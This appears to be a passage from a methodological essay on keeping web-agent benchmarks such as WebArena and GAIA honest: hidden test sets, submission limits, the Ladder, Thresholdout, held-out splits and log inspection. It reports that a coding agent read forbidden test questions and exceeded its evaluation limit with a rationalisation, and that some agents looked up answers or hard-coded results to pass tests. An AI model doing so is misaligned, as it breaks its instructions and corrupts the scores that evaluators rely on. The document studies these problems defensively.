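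ALFRED, the benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, adapts this arrangement to agents that act. The agent runs on the developer's computer and saves its actions to a file, and the organisers' server replays them and checks the result. The developer can still see the test rooms and instructions. The rules forbid agents to use the simulator's internal data about the test rooms, but the organisers can't tell from the saved actions how the agent chose them. The organisers of the Embodied AI Workshop's *Generalist Language Grounding Agents Challenge* (2023) therefore planned to inspect the winners' code.

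AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as shopping and email, also has developers run the test themselves. According to StonyBrookNLP's *appworld leaderboard*, they pack the agent's outputs into an encrypted file and upload it for automatic scoring. The encryption is meant to keep the outputs out of language models' training data. It doesn't stop developers from reading the test tasks on their own machines.

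WebArena could use replay too, since its sites restart in the same state. But hidden answers would protect it less than they protect GAIA, because a developer could quickly find many of them on the sites. For example, it would take a minute or two to look up in the store's back office which customer has the most cancellations. The checkers' quirks would stay hidden, such as which subforum a post has to go to.

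### Hidden tasks run on submitted code

Organisers can keep the tasks hidden by running the agent themselves. EvalAI, a platform for machine-learning contests, supports this. The developer packs the agent into a Docker image and uploads it. The server then runs the agent alongside the test environment and computes the score. Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, in which simulated robots do housework, recommends the same method.

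If the image contains everything the agent needs, the organiser can cut off the agent's internet connection so that the tasks never leave the server. Most high-scoring WebArena agents can't run this way because they call commercial models over the internet. The organiser could allow connections only to the model's provider, but the provider would then receive the tasks. If the agent uses the developer's account, the developer may also be able to read every prompt in the provider's logs, so the organiser would have to use its own account and pay for it.

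Web tasks are harder to hide than questions. An organiser can send a hidden question to a commercial model once, with no developer involved. A web agent needs the developer's scaffold and calls the model at every step, perhaps 30 times per task, so the model's provider receives a full record of the task and the site. The provider may also compete on the benchmark, as OpenAI does when it publishes WebArena scores for its own agent.

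ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each for ARC-AGI-2. It uses the private set for contest entries that run without internet access and the semi-private set for commercial models. The second set is called semi-private because the models' providers could in principle record the puzzles.

SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark from Scale AI, divides its 1,865 tasks by the source of the code. The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects. Scale holds out another 858, from 12 other open-source projects, so that it can check later for overfitting to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale publishes results on them but not the tasks. Private code is also unlikely to be in a model's training data, which gives it another advantage over WebArena's open-source sites.

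### Hidden tasks served to the developer's agent

A WebArena organiser could also host the sites and let developers keep their agents:

1. The organiser starts a fresh copy of the sites and sends the agent an instruction and a web address.
2. The agent works from the developer's computer, requesting pages and sending clicks.
3. The organiser runs the checker on the answer or on the site's database.
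4. After the last task, the organiser returns the overall success rate.

The developer doesn't have to hand over any code or model, and the checkers stay hidden. But every instruction and page passes through the developer's computer, so the tasks are secret only until the first run. By the second run, the developer may have read the records of the first and fixed the failures, just as on the public tasks.

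A person could also help the agent during the test. BEHAVIOR offers a similar option, in which the organisers connect to a server that the entrant runs. Stanford plans to limit the time for each action and each attempt, which would make human help harder. Time limits are harder to apply to web agents, because a slow model may need a minute for one step.

The safest approach is to use each task only once per developer. With 400 hidden tasks, an organiser could offer each developer four tests of 100 tasks. For an agent that completes 60% of its tasks, the standard error of its score would be 4.9 points on each test, compared with 2.4 points on a single test of all 400. The organiser would also have to run a reference agent on each test, in case one is harder than the others.

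### Public and hidden scores for the same agents

A few agents and models have scores on both public and hidden tasks:

| Benchmark | Agent or model | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Trase | 70.3% | nearly 67% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | early version of OpenAI's o3 | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 23% | about 18% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5 | about 23% | about 15% |

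All four scores are lower on the hidden tasks, but none of the gaps is good evidence of overfitting. The GAIA figures come from *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, published by Red Cell Partners, an investor in the agent's developer. With 165 public and 300 hidden questions, the gap of about 3 points has a standard error of 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

The o3 result compares 400 public puzzles with 100 semi-private ones. The gap is 7.1 points with a standard error of 4.7, and ARC Prize has acknowledged that it didn't match the difficulty of the sets in that version of the test.

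On SWE-bench Pro, the hidden scores come from start-ups' code, which may simply be harder to work with, so a drop from the public score is not necessarily due to overfitting. Comparing the drops of different models gives a rough check. GPT-5's score fell about 3 points further than Claude Opus 4.1's, a difference of roughly eight tasks out of 276, which is too small to suggest that either model had overfitted more. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better comparison because they come from open-source projects, like the public ones.

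AppWorld's two test sets differ by design. According to *Toolcompass* (2026), all 417 Challenge tasks require at least one of two apps that no training task uses, while the 168 Normal tasks don't. The Challenge tasks are also more complex, averaging 2.0 apps and 10.5 different functions per task, against 1.5 and 8.2 for the Normal set, according to *TabAgent* (2026). The best agent listed in *AppWorld Normal*, which uses GPT-4o, completed 48.8% of the Normal tasks. In the original AppWorld paper, the best GPT-4o result on the Challenge set was about 30%. Unfamiliar apps and longer tasks could account for the whole difference in scores.

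### How repeated submissions leak a hidden set

Developers can learn a little about the hidden tasks from every score. On a test of 300 questions, one more correct answer adds a third of a percentage point, so a developer can change a single answer, resubmit the file and see whether the score changes. GAIA's leaderboard gives separate scores for three levels of difficulty, so one submission could test three guesses, one at each level.

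Developers can also fit a hidden set without trying to cheat or seeing any of its tasks. Suppose a developer submits the 20 worthless prompt changes from the earlier example one by one to a server with 400 hidden tasks and keeps those that raise the score. Each change alters the result on 2% of the tasks. If reruns always gave the same results, the final score would be about 5.5 points too high on average.

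ARC Prize had this problem with the first ARC-AGI test. Four contests used the same 100 private puzzles, and ARC Prize estimates that entrants received more than 10,000 scores on them. It gave this as one reason for replacing the test.

The simplest defence is a limit on submissions. Kim and colleagues explain that ALFRED's limit of one a week is meant to discourage tuning a model's settings on the test set. At that rate, testing the 20 prompt changes would take almost five months. The limit only works if each team has one account, so the 2023 contest disqualified anyone who sent repeated entries from different email addresses. MiniAppBench's *MiniApp Leaderboard*, which uses 400 hidden references to test generated web apps, allows one submission a day.

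Strict submission limits also make it harder for honest developers to debug their entries. The organiser of one AIcrowd contest explains in *multiple dead submissions* that entrants could originally submit five times a day, to limit overfitting. The organisers raised the limit to 20 because entrants needed more attempts to debug. A separate practice server with public tasks would be a better solution, because developers could find technical faults there without using up their test submissions.

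Organisers can also delay feedback. In a contest run by DrivenData, the leaderboard left out part of the test set until the contest closed, so entrants had no scores on that part to tune against. Kaggle's private test sets work the same way, which may be one reason Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting there. Delay suits a contest with a closing date better than a leaderboard that stays open for years.

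### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards that stay open. It announces a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. They describe it in terms of error rates, but it works the same way with success rates:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, for example 5 points.
2. For each new entry, the organiser computes the exact score on the hidden tasks and keeps it secret.
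3. If the exact score is more than one step above the last announced score, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and announces the result.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the last announced score.

Here is how five submissions to a test with 400 hidden tasks might go:

| Submission | Exact score (secret) | More than 5 points above the last announcement? | Announced score |
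|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.50% | first entry | 50% |
| 2 | 53.25% | no | 50% |
| 3 | 56.00% | yes | 55% |
| 4 | 59.50% | no | 55% |
| 5 | 60.75% | yes | 60% |

After the second submission, the developer knows only that the new version didn't score above 55%. It may be slightly better or much worse than the first. Trying the 20 small prompt changes on this leaderboard would not help the developer, because each moves the score by less than a point, which is too little to change the announcement.

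The Ladder works because it limits how many different sequences of scores a developer could see. With two possible next steps after each ordinary score, 100 submissions allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 31 digits. If the Ladder's announced score starts at 50% and never goes above 70%, it can take only five values and can't fall, so 100 submissions allow just 4.6 million sequences. Counting every point along these sequences, there are about 92 million different agents the developer might submit.

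That is still a large number, but the error limit depends on its logarithm. With 812 independent hidden tasks and 95% confidence, the formula used earlier for adaptive testing gives a maximum error of 12 points instead of 21. The announced score can also lag behind the best exact score by up to one step.

A limit of 12 points is a weak guarantee, and Blum and Hardt's general error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes about eight times as many. With a few hundred web tasks, the practical benefit is that developers can't climb the leaderboard by collecting many tiny, lucky gains, but they also can't see real improvements smaller than a step. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a second version that sets the step automatically by testing whether the new entry's lead over the previous best is statistically significant.

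### Thresholdout

Dwork and co-authors proposed a related method, Thresholdout, in 2015. The organiser computes each entry's score on both a public and a hidden set. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the organiser returns the public score, which the developer could have computed anyway. Otherwise, the organiser returns the hidden score with random noise added. The organiser also varies the threshold slightly at random and stops answering after a fixed number of large differences.

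Suppose the threshold is about 6 points. If an agent scores 60% on the public tasks and 57% on the hidden ones, the developer gets back 60%. If the hidden score is 50% instead, the developer might get back 51%, a warning that the agent has overfitted to the public tasks. The developer gets an estimate of the hidden score only when the two scores differ by more than the threshold.

Thresholdout needs large public and hidden task sets. Even with 400 independent tasks in each, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms would therefore miss most of the overfitting that plausibly occurs on WebArena. The public and hidden tasks also have to be equally hard, or a difference in difficulty could trigger the warning without any overfitting.

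Both methods limit only what developers learn from scores. They help little when the organiser sends the tasks to the developer's own agent, because the developer can read the agent's records and judge most of the attempts without the official scores.

### Results that never reach the hidden set

A hidden test is no help if developers report only their public score. GAIA has had a hidden test since 2023, but many papers report results only on its 165 public questions. *AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for doing this. Most earlier papers used the public questions, so using them again makes comparison easier, and some versions of its method need the correct answers while the agent is working.

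Agent KB is a library of lessons from other tasks that an agent consults before retrying a question. Some versions retry only the questions the agent got wrong, which requires the answer key. The simplest version retries every question, so Tang and colleagues could also have tested it on the hidden questions. It raised a GPT-4.1 agent's score from 55.15% to 61.21%. The baseline run cost about $84, so running the same agent on the 300 hidden questions would have cost roughly $150.

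Including the hidden questions would have given a more precise estimate of Agent KB's gain. On the public questions, Agent KB fixed 25 wrong answers and introduced 15 new ones, a gain of 6.1 points with a standard error of 3.8. If the same pattern held on the hidden questions, using both sets would have reduced the standard error to about 2.3.

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents such as Claude Code improve other agents. They used 50 GAIA questions for development and 87 for validation, with no test set. They explain that the official test is private, that "the community evaluates on validation", and that dividing 137 questions three ways would make each set too small. They describe the two sets as coming from separate public splits. But the sets add up to exactly the 137 text-only questions they found in the public set, so both probably come from there.

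The third reason is sound, but anyone can still take a private test by uploading answers. The main comparison produced 24 finished agents for GAIA, so testing them all would have taken 24 submissions. Instead, Ursekar and colleagues chose the version with the best validation score and reported its result on the same 87 questions.

In one of their runs, a coding agent raised the validation score on a set of maths problems from 78% to 92%, but the score on a separate test didn't show the improvement. With only 60 validation problems, luck may explain much of the gain. If the same thing happened on GAIA, they couldn't have detected it, because their set-up had no separate test there.

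In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) reports that his company's agent answered 75.2% of GAIA's public questions correctly, and he lists a submission to the hidden test among the steps needed before making stronger claims. He also corrects the company's earlier figure of 77.6%, which mixed results from single attempts with results from the best of several. Choosing the best attempt requires the answer key, so developers cannot do it on GAIA's hidden questions, where each submission contains one answer per question.

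Even outside evaluators use GAIA's public questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 23 evaluations on the 165 public questions. Independent runs prevent developers from picking their best run, but developers may already have tuned their agents on those questions. GAIA's organisers have since closed their leaderboard for public questions because "it was no longer informative". A WebArena organiser could go further and list only agents with a score on hidden tasks, showing the public score next to it.

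Luck can still inflate a score on a hidden test. GAIA's leaderboard lists only the best run for entries from GAIA's own team. If 20 versions of an agent each had a true success rate of 90%, the best of them would score about 3 points too high on 300 questions.

### What a hidden test costs

Someone has to write the tasks and replace them as they leak. GAIA's questions took about two hours each, or more than 900 hours in total, and web tasks with checkers take longer. ALFRED's organisers also have to receive files by email and watch for teams with several accounts.

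When the organiser runs the agents, it also pays for the computing. The GAIA runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost between $73 and $1,686 each, or $0.44 to $10 per question. At those prices, a run on 400 tasks would cost roughly $180 to $4,100. Web tasks may cost more or less, but a popular leaderboard could receive a hundred entries a year. BEHAVIOR's organisers say that limited computing power allows them to run only the top few entries on hidden tasks. This is a sensible compromise, because luck on the public tasks may affect which entries are chosen but can't inflate their scores on the hidden tasks.

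A hidden test also makes developers dependent on whoever runs it. Ai2, a research institute that hosted leaderboards for other benchmarks, announced that it would stop accepting submissions in mid-May 2025. CodaLab, a widely used contest platform, stopped processing entries on 20 January 2026 (Letournel, 2026, *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server*). Contests could move to its successor only if their organisers were still available to move them. Access can be a problem even while a server is running. In *Request Submission Permission*, a public request to GAIA's organisers, lliangchen reports finishing an evaluation and then learning that the account wasn't authorised to submit. By contrast, anyone with a copy of WebArena's public tasks can keep using them.

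The most serious drawback of a hidden test set for WebArena is that outsiders can't check its tasks for errors. On the discussion page for GAIA's data, *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, users have opened at least five threads about public answers they believe are wrong. Miyai and colleagues found that about a fifth of the WebArena tasks they considered were faulty. At the same rate, a hidden set of 400 would contain about 80 faulty tasks, and a developer whose agent failed them couldn't find out why.

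Keeping the test set private also makes a drop in score harder to explain. Kim and colleagues' model did well in ALFRED's validation rooms but poorly on the test. They write that a private test set prevents overfitting but makes such differences difficult to analyse, and they ask whether it is worth it.

Organisers can reduce both problems by having outside reviewers check the hidden tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing each batch of tasks after its last use. Developers could then see where their agents failed, and anyone could fix faulty checkers and recompute the old scores. For WebArena, this would mean writing perhaps 100 new tasks for every round of testing.

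## Safeguards when every task is public

A hidden test needs an organiser and a steady supply of new tasks. Without one, developers, benchmark authors and outside evaluators can still limit overfitting to WebArena's 812 public tasks, but each measure catches only some of it:

| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| developers set some templates aside | lucky choices between versions, rules that fit one template | site knowledge, developers who look at the held-out tasks |
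| developers report more about their work | tips from scored tasks, the best of many runs | whatever they leave out |
| authors generate new websites | knowledge of WebArena's sites | habits that only suit generated sites |
| authors change how the sites behave | shortcuts that rely on the sites staying the same | knowledge that survives the change |
| outsiders run agents and inspect the logs | lucky runs, answers inside a scaffold | tuning that took place before the run |

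### Setting templates aside before the work begins

The developer of a new agent can make a test set out of WebArena's own tasks:

1. Group the templates that require the same work, and set aside about a third of the 241 templates at random, keeping each group together. This gives roughly 270 held-out tasks. Publish the list.
2. Move the configuration files for these tasks, which contain the answers, to a place that neither the team nor its software can reach.
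3. Decide how to choose the final version, for example by its average over three runs on the other 540 tasks.
4. Tune on those 540 tasks as often as necessary.
5. Freeze the model, prompts, tips and memory, and score the agent once on the held-out tasks.
6. Publish that score. If the team then reads the failures and improves the agent, publish the later score next to the first one.

Scoring the agent "once" can include several runs, as long as the team fixes their number beforehand and averages all of them.

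A version that scored best on the tuning tasks by luck has no advantage on the held-out tasks, and neither does a rule that fits only one tuning template. The first held-out score is therefore a fair estimate of how well the agent handles unfamiliar kinds of task on WebArena's sites. SteP's "/user/" rule would still help on the held-out tasks because they use the same sites.

If an agent completes 60% of such tasks, its score on 270 tasks has a standard error of 3.0 points, or 4.4 if results within a template correlate at 0.5. With that correlation, the gap between tuning and held-out scores has a standard error of about 5.4 points, so even a 10-point gap could be due to chance. The held-out score is still useful because it avoids the winner's curse.

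This protocol's main weakness is that it depends on trust. The held-out tasks are public, and outsiders can't tell whether a team scored five versions on them and published the best. If the five were equally good and their results correlated at 0.75, publishing the best would add 2 to 3 points to the score. Reading the failures on those tasks and fixing them could add much more. A dated list of held-out templates proves when the team made the split, but not whether it used those tasks during development.

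A team can also contaminate its held-out tasks by accident. The people who wrote OpenAI's site prompts had access to all 812 tasks, so a team that copies those prompts may use information about its held-out tasks without looking at them. The model may also have seen the tasks in training.

### Splits for automated tuning

VeRO, in which coding agents improve other agents, has splits close to this protocol. Ursekar and colleagues fixed them with a random seed and released them with the code:

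| Benchmark | Tuning | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 50 | 87 | none |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 98 | none | 100 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 59 | 60 | 486 |
| τ-bench Retail (customer service) | 100 | 20 | 115 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 46 | 45 | 80 |

The retail tasks show why a separate test set matters. With only 20 validation tasks, picking the best of five equally good versions would inflate the validation score by about 6 points if the versions' results correlate at 0.75. The score on the 115 test tasks wouldn't have this bias.

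GPQA had no validation set, so Ursekar and colleagues chose the best version by its score on the 98 tuning questions. They acknowledge that this risks overfitting, but accepted the risk because a further split would have left too few questions from each scientific field. The main danger is that they picked a weaker version than they could have. The test score should still be fair, because it comes from 100 other questions.

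In a separate experiment on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no separate test set, they tuned and scored on the same tasks, as developers do on WebArena. The best of three runs raised the number of completed tasks from 27 to 33. The agent completed 12 tasks it had previously failed but failed 6 it had previously completed, so the gain of 6.7 percentage points has a standard error of 4.7, which doesn't account for picking the best run. In another run, the final version completed 27 of the 89 tasks, the same number as the original agent, although an intermediate version had looked better, completing 9 of 20 sampled tasks.

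When a coding agent does the tuning, telling it to respect the split isn't enough. Ursekar and colleagues tested this by instructing Claude Code not to look at GPQA's test questions and to run at most eight evaluations on the tuning questions, without enforcing either rule. It printed a test question and its answer while checking the data format, and later looked at other test questions. It also ran nine evaluations by its own count, and justified the extra one by counting a repeat as shared.

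VeRO normally blocks access to the test data and enforces a limit on evaluations. The experiment was a single run, but WebArena developers who use coding agents should take the same precautions because the benchmark's answers are in ordinary files.

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* selects the checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to report by its success on new goals for familiar tasks, averaged over three neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise. This makes the new goals a validation set, so results on them may be slightly too high. The tasks that never appeared in training were not used to choose the checkpoint, so they are the cleaner test, as held-out templates would be on WebArena.

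### What developers should report

Few readers can rerun an agent, so they need enough information to judge how much tuning may have raised its score:

- The number of full evaluations, counting every version. Readers can then estimate the winner's curse.
- The origin of all prompts, tips and stored routines, especially whether any came from failures on the scored tasks.
- The score without site knowledge, which ColorBrowserAgent's developers reported for WebArena-Lite.
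- The average and standard error over several runs of the final version.

Some papers already report how their benchmarks relate to their training data. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) does this in a table, which labels WebArena "in-domain" because it is the same environment as in training, and WorkArena a different environment. The table counts VisualWebArena as out-of-domain because its tasks are different. That is a little generous, since VisualWebArena also has a shop and a Reddit-style forum, but readers have the information to disagree.

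A result can look different once readers know how many runs were done. In one comparison, *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* averages the top two of ten reinforcement learning runs, to match a similar selection in the method it compares them with. If the ten runs differed only by chance, the top two would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues report that one set-up averaged 51% on the retail tasks over three runs and reached 72% in its best run. If they had published only the best run, readers would expect far too high a score from a typical one.

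Repeated runs are expensive, so *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* mostly relies on single runs without error bars. A run on the live websites of Online Mind2Web cost $452 on average. Developers should also report the exact model version and the date, because providers can change a model without renaming it. Together AI did this with DeepSeek R1, so evaluations from before and after the change aren't comparable.

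Error bars from repeated runs don't reveal overfitting, because a tip that fits a scored task helps in every run. Scoring the agent without site knowledge is more informative, but developers may have tuned the rest of the scaffold on the same tasks. WebArena's leaderboard requires a record of the submitted run, but the other reporting is voluntary.

### Newly generated websites

Benchmark authors can repair the checkers, as in WebArena Verified, but that leaves the tasks public. New websites would make most of an agent's knowledge of the old ones useless, and AI agents can now build them. Zhou (2026), in *WebArena-Infinity*, presents a generator that has produced 10 websites with 1,260 tasks. Shuyan Zhou was also the lead author of the original WebArena paper. In the project's README, WebArena (2026) describes a process that works roughly like this:

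1. A person supplies a product manual or a description of an app, such as Gmail's instructions for organising mail.
2. A coding agent builds a working web app with realistic data, writes tasks at several levels of difficulty, and writes a program to check each task.
3. A browser agent attempts the tasks through the app's pages, as a user would.
4. The coding agent, which can also see the app's internals, looks for faults and revises the app, the tasks and the checkers. Then the cycle repeats.

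WebArena advertises the project as "continuous and scalable web agent evaluation in evolving environments". The ready-made websites won't stay a fresh test for long, because anyone can download them with their tasks and checkers. But an organiser could generate a new batch of websites for each round, keep it private until the round begins and publish it afterwards. Tips about menus in WebArena's shop would help little on these new sites, so the test would catch overfitting that a split by template misses.

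Generating the sites would be cheap, but making a good test from them is harder. InfiniteWeb, a similar project, reports a cost of $1.93 per website, so 40 sites would cost less than $100.

WebArena-Infinity's small number of sites limits its precision. If results on the same site correlate at 0.05, its 1,260 tasks give about as much precision as 174 independent tasks. A recurring test should therefore have many sites with a few tasks each.

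The checkers are a bigger concern. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) presents VeriEnv, another generator, with 7,400 tasks on about 150 websites. Four graduate students evaluated it and found that the share of correct checkers was lower than the share of tasks that could be carried out. WebArena's own checkers have faults too, but a recurring test would need new repairs for every batch. Microsoft's *Echoverse* similarly argues that generating environments is now common and that their quality has become the bottleneck.

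Faulty checkers also make the first results harder to interpret. Zhou reports notably lower success rates on the generated sites than on hand-built benchmarks. The gap could come from demanding tasks, from checkers that reject correct work, or both.

The batches would also vary in difficulty, so the organiser would have to run the same reference agents in every round.

Developers could use the public generator to produce any amount of practice material. Practice on many sites can teach general skills, so this isn't necessarily bad. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on a large collection of web tasks and tested it only on websites absent from training. Its success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

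If one coding model builds all the sites, however, agents could learn its usual design choices, such as where it puts a settings menu. Testing agents on a new batch of sites from the same model wouldn't reveal this. *WebAnything* (2026), which has 12,984 tasks so far, may reduce the problem by reconstructing real websites from their addresses. The safest check would be a smaller set of tasks on sites that people built.

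### Changing how the sites behave

Authors can also keep the tasks and change the conditions. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) put a proxy, a program that relays and can rewrite web traffic, between the agent and the websites. This required no changes to the benchmark's code or the agent's. In some runs the proxy delayed pages by ten seconds and showed a network error. In others it returned a server error. They then repeated the runs with an instruction to refresh the page after an error.

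They tested a different agent on each benchmark, all with GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | No faults | Network errors | Network errors, told to refresh | Server errors | Server errors, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (SteP) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL (copies of popular sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

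Network errors cut SteP's average number of steps on WebArena from 12.6 to 3.2, because SteP tended to declare the task impossible instead of trying again. The instruction to refresh recovered between a third and about half of the lost successes on WebArena and nearly all of them on WebVoyager.

These agents handled unreliable websites badly, but that isn't evidence of overfitting. An error page can stop a general agent as easily as one with special rules for WebArena, and Kara and colleagues had no second agent on WebArena for comparison.

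Without faults, SteP completed only 12.4% of 660 WebArena tasks (excluding the map) with GPT-4o, compared with 33.5% of the full benchmark in its developers' own run with GPT-4 Turbo. Kara and colleagues found that the proxy itself didn't lower scores. SteP therefore did badly with a newer model or a different set-up even on the tasks its developers had written policies for, which makes its poor results on WebChoreArena weaker evidence of overfitting than they first appear.

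To test for overfitting, the proxy would have to change things that only a tuned agent relies on, while leaving every task possible. For example, it could rename some menus and move forum profiles from "/user/" to another address, which would break SteP's rule. The organiser could run each agent with and without its site-specific prompts, on both the original and the changed sites. If the prompts helped only on the original sites, the agent would have relied on details that the proxy changed.

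Checkers that test page addresses would need matching changes. The changes would also have to vary from round to round, or developers could add the new addresses to their prompts. Facts that stay true, such as which answer a checker requires, would still raise the score.

### Outside runs and log inspection

Developers can't choose which run to publish if someone else runs the agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 attempts at tasks with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. WebArena isn't one of the benchmarks, but the method would suit it. The leaderboard's software can start each agent in an isolated environment, records every call to the language model, and passes the result to the benchmark's checker.

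The researchers also inspected logs from four of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model searches the logs for behaviour they described, such as looking up the benchmark's answers. They then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had obtained the reference answer from a published dataset or paper. On two other benchmarks, some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

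By inspecting the logs, the researchers also found test answers inside a scaffold. The official code for τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, includes an agent that receives worked examples in its prompt, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test set. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they discarded all of its results. They could not have detected the problem from the scores alone. The leak was in the benchmark's own repository, so even a developer who follows the official instructions can end up with test answers in an agent.

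A similar inspection of WebArena agents would reveal every tip in their prompts. An inspector would easily notice ColorBrowserAgent's tip about the page where the benchmark checks Nintendo tasks. An instruction to open a certain menu would be harder to judge, because it looks the same whether it came from a manual or from a failure on a scored task. Inspection can also miss cases, and checking flagged logs reveals false alarms but not how many cases the tool overlooked.

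An outside run also can't undo earlier tuning on the public tasks. To estimate the effect of that tuning, the evaluator needs a reference agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* includes a general-purpose scaffold that works on several benchmarks. Specialised scaffolds beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. Those wins don't prove overfitting, because a specialised scaffold may have better tools. On WebArena, an evaluator could run a specialised and a general scaffold with the same model, first on the public tasks and then on new ones that need the same tools. If the specialised scaffold lost most of its lead on the new tasks, tuning on the public ones would be the likely reason.
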